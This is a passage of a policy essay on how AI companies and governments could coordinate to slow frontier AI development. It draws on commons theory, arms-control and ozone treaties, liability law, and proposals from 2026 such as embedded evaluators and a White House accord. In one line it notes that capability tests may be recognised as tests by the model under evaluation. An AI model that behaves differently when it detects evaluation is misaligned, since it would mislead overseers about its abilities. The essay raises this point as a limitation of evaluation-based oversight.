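A commons needs clear boundaries, so that its members know who may use it. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so the group is easy to identify, but keeping others out is much harder. A foreign company, or a group that builds on a published model, would be outside an agreement among American companies and could profit from their restraint, just as a new herder could profit after the others had cut their herds.

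The rules should also suit local conditions. The villagers of Törbel could count cows, but AI developers have no equally good unit to measure. A limit on computing power becomes looser as researchers find more efficient methods, and a limit on capability depends on tests that a model may recognise as tests. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a five-step scheme that begins with tests for dangerous capabilities and takes effect each time a model fails. This trigger follows the danger more closely than a fixed schedule would, but only if the tests are sound.

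Ostrom concluded that people subject to the rules should be able to help change them. Villagers suffered most of the damage from overgrazing their own pasture, so their interests were a fair guide to how much grazing to allow. But most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm do not own AI companies, so a club of developers could follow this principle perfectly and still choose a pace of development that suited only its members.

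The people who monitor a commons should be its users or answer to them. Herders can monitor each other because they see each other's animals every day. Developers cannot see each other's training runs and would not want a competitor to inspect theirs, so they need an outside monitor whom they all trust and none of them can fire for an unwelcome report.

Penalties in Ostrom's successful cases usually start small and grow with repeated offences. Fudenberg and Koh consider a much harsher rule, under which both companies pace until one breaks the agreement, and then both race for ever. The threat can work in their model, where nobody misreads the evidence. In practice a single false alarm would end cooperation, and the resulting race would endanger the whole world. A more sensible scale would begin with publishing the breach, continue with fines and end with the loss of access to advanced chips.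 A government would have to impose most of these penalties, because companies cannot impose them on each other.

Members also need a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. Developers will disagree about whether a new model exceeds an agreed limit, and a lawsuit could easily outlast the model's time in use. A standing panel of technical experts would suit them better.

The remaining principles concern the world outside the group. Governments should recognise the members' right to organise, though antitrust law may deny competitors that right. Finally, a large commons needs small groups organised within larger ones, as when farmers on one canal belong to an association for the whole river. For AI, the levels would be the company, the country and an agreement between countries.

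### Three treaties

States have no government above them, so treaties show how much rivals can achieve by agreement alone.

| Treaty | What it limited | How members checked each other | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and measurements of the air | Members phased out almost all of the production |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites and a joint commission | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
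| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme |

Chemical companies had less to lose from the Montreal Protocol because they could sell substitutes for the substances it banned. Members also restricted trade in these substances with countries that stayed out. Suppose joining costs a country $10 million, while staying out costs it $1 million in lost trade with each partner that has joined. The country is better off joining once more than ten partners have done so, which means early members make it easier to recruit the rest. Richer countries also helped pay poorer countries' costs, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

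The protocol also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Scientists could detect the increase without inspecting factories because they could measure the gas in the air.

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves largely open to retaliation, so that neither would be tempted to strike first. Each used its own satellites to watch the other and promised not to interfere with the other's. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty. But verification could not ensure that both countries still wanted the treaty. In December 2001 the United States gave the required six months'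 notice of withdrawal, because it wanted defences against missiles from countries other than Russia.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable means of verification, and one result was that the laboratory behind the Sverdlovsk outbreak could keep operating. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest laboratories, and AI developers could make the same objection.

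A large AI data centre is as hard to hide as a missile-defence radar. But a satellite cannot show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, just as it cannot show whether a fermenter contains vaccine or anthrax. In Gan's model, the danger depends on how computing power is divided between these two uses. A treaty on the speed of AI development would therefore need inspectors inside the companies, or chips that report how they are used.

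The trade measures could work quite well for AI, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Governments could offer access to chips as a reward for joining. Substitutes are a harder problem, because companies could sell better services based on existing models, but no harmless product offers the advantages of a much more capable model.

The terms of withdrawal would also need to change. Six months' notice was reasonable when a missile defence took years to build, but an AI developer that had prepared in secret could do far more in that time.

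### Making companies pay for more of the harm

Liability law can encourage restraint without any agreement among rivals. In the example of five firms, each firm saved 10 by skipping a safeguard, caused 100 of expected harm and bore only 5 of it. If courts made a firm pay for another 6 of that harm, it would keep the safeguard even if every rival skipped it.

Liability fails to deter a firm when the damage would bankrupt it. Suppose skipping a safeguard creates a one in a thousand chance of 100,000 in damage, an expected harm of 100. A firm worth 5,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most 5, and it still gains by skipping the safeguard if the safeguard costs more than 5. A catastrophe that destroyed society might also leave no court to sue in.

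Compulsory insurance helps a little, because an insurer charges for the risk in advance and has a reason to inspect the company. In the American nuclear industry, each operator must buy private insurance, and under the Price-Anderson Act all operators must pay into a shared fund if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's policy covers. This gives them a reason to care about each other's safety, which competing AI developers often lack. The fund comes to roughly $16 billion, though, and operators owe nothing beyond that unless Congress changes the law.

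The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, suppose the missing safeguard also has a 5% chance of causing a near miss. A penalty of 2,000 for each near miss, which the firm could afford, would cost it 100 on average, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe. But a court would have to estimate how close the world came to disaster, which is difficult. Large penalties would also give companies a strong reason to conceal near misses, so this approach also depends on good monitoring.

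Liability can therefore improve a company's incentives where the company could afford the damage. For the largest catastrophes, somebody has to set limits beforehand.

### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. By September, 1,386 people had signed the statement. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives.

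This modest request was useful because an assurance game depends on tools for checking what others do, but it committed nobody to using them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. That definition would require agreement on how to measure capability, which is one thing the tools would have to provide.

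*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks. They would check whether the company kept its promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

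Embedded evaluators are the most promising of these proposals because they address the hidden progress that makes pacing fragile. Fudenberg and Koh reach the same conclusion and suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal what they have not yet released. Evaluators who report only to the company make it safer, but to reassure anyone else, they must be able to tell rivals or a government how far the company has got.

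Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined legislation that would require such evaluators and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. Unlike a voluntary promise, legislation would also apply to companies that refuse to take part.

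Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety research an extra year or two. In Gan's main scenario, the best common rule that delays the companies by at most 12 months reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, assuming that safety research continues at its usual rate during the delay. The value of a delay may also depend on when it comes. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

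The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is weaker where it matters most for a race. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan observes that the accord sets no penalties, does not address speed and does not require the companies to publish the audits. Rivals therefore learn little about each other from it.

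The companies have since accepted some deadlines, which make it easier to see who is late. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by the same date. A separate government task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI early in 2027, which would be a natural time to add the missing parts.

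Gan is pessimistic about voluntary promises. In his model, a pledge to go slowly would collapse because each company could gain by speeding up again. But the companies in his model choose one level of research and keep to it, so they cannot punish or reward each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other immediately, and their promises sometimes hold. Real companies fall between the two models, and better monitoring would move them closer to Fudenberg and Koh's.

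There is less to assess between countries. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to continue talking, steps that Amodei applauds. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It places no limits on either side, but limits can follow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty nine years later.

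Amodei's own position shows how difficult the next step would be. He wants a safety agreement with China but also wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. An American lead may make it safer for American companies to slow down, but Chinese leaders have little reason to accept a pace that keeps them behind. A government that withholds chips in all circumstances also cannot offer them as a reward for cooperation.

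### Objections to coordination

An agreement among competitors to slow down looks much like a cartel, which antitrust law forbids. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. This obstacle is probably manageable. Gan explains that the US Department of Justice judges qualifying joint ventures and standards under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement on safety standards is easier to defend than one on prices. Companies would also have less need to agree among themselves if Congress set the limits.

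A related fear is that the rules will protect companies that are already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom. But he points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it proposed to slow everyone down. He does not want the industry to regulate itself or Amodei to have so much power over the result.

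Karpf's argument supports letting public authorities set the pace, but it is a weak reason to have no limit. The herders' example shows that restraint collapses if newcomers can ignore it, so an effective rule will restrict new companies to some extent. Regulators can reduce the unfairness by applying the rule to any system above a certain level of danger, whoever builds it, and by leaving smaller systems alone. They should be suspicious if a proposed rule is expensive for newcomers and costs the leading companies nothing.

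The same machinery could concentrate power in a government. An authority that can enter every laboratory and stop any project might use that power to favour its friends or to take the technology for itself. Saeri and colleagues give this worry some support. Their experts put the chance of a catastrophe from the centralisation of power above 10% even with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, while their estimate for competition fell to 7%. Replacing a race with a monopoly could therefore do more harm than good.

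But competitors can coordinate without merging. A limit on the pace of development leaves several companies in business, and inspectors can have the authority to report but not to give orders. A race also concentrates power if the winner gains an overwhelming lead. The objection that coordination concentrates power is strongest against proposals for a single national or international project, and much weaker against shared limits enforced by independent courts.

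Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. On the very optimistic assumption that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. More realistically, AI would prevent fewer deaths, so a smaller reduction would be enough.

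This calculation supports a delay only if the delay makes people safer. If careful companies wait a year while careless ones catch up, the danger might not fall, and patients would still be harmed by the delay. That harm is a good argument against one company pausing while its rivals continue, and against a pause without a plan for using the time. It is a much weaker argument against a shared limit during which safety research makes progress.

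The last objection is a moral one, that blaming the race lets executives say they had no choice. This excuse would have some merit in a pure prisoner's dilemma, where one company's restraint would achieve little. It is much weaker in an assurance game, where what each company does depends on what it expects of the others, so every executive who calls the race unstoppable makes the others more likely to race. Without waiting for anyone else to act, company leaders can let evaluators in, tell rivals what they have built and support a law that would bind their own companies, and they are responsible for whether they do.
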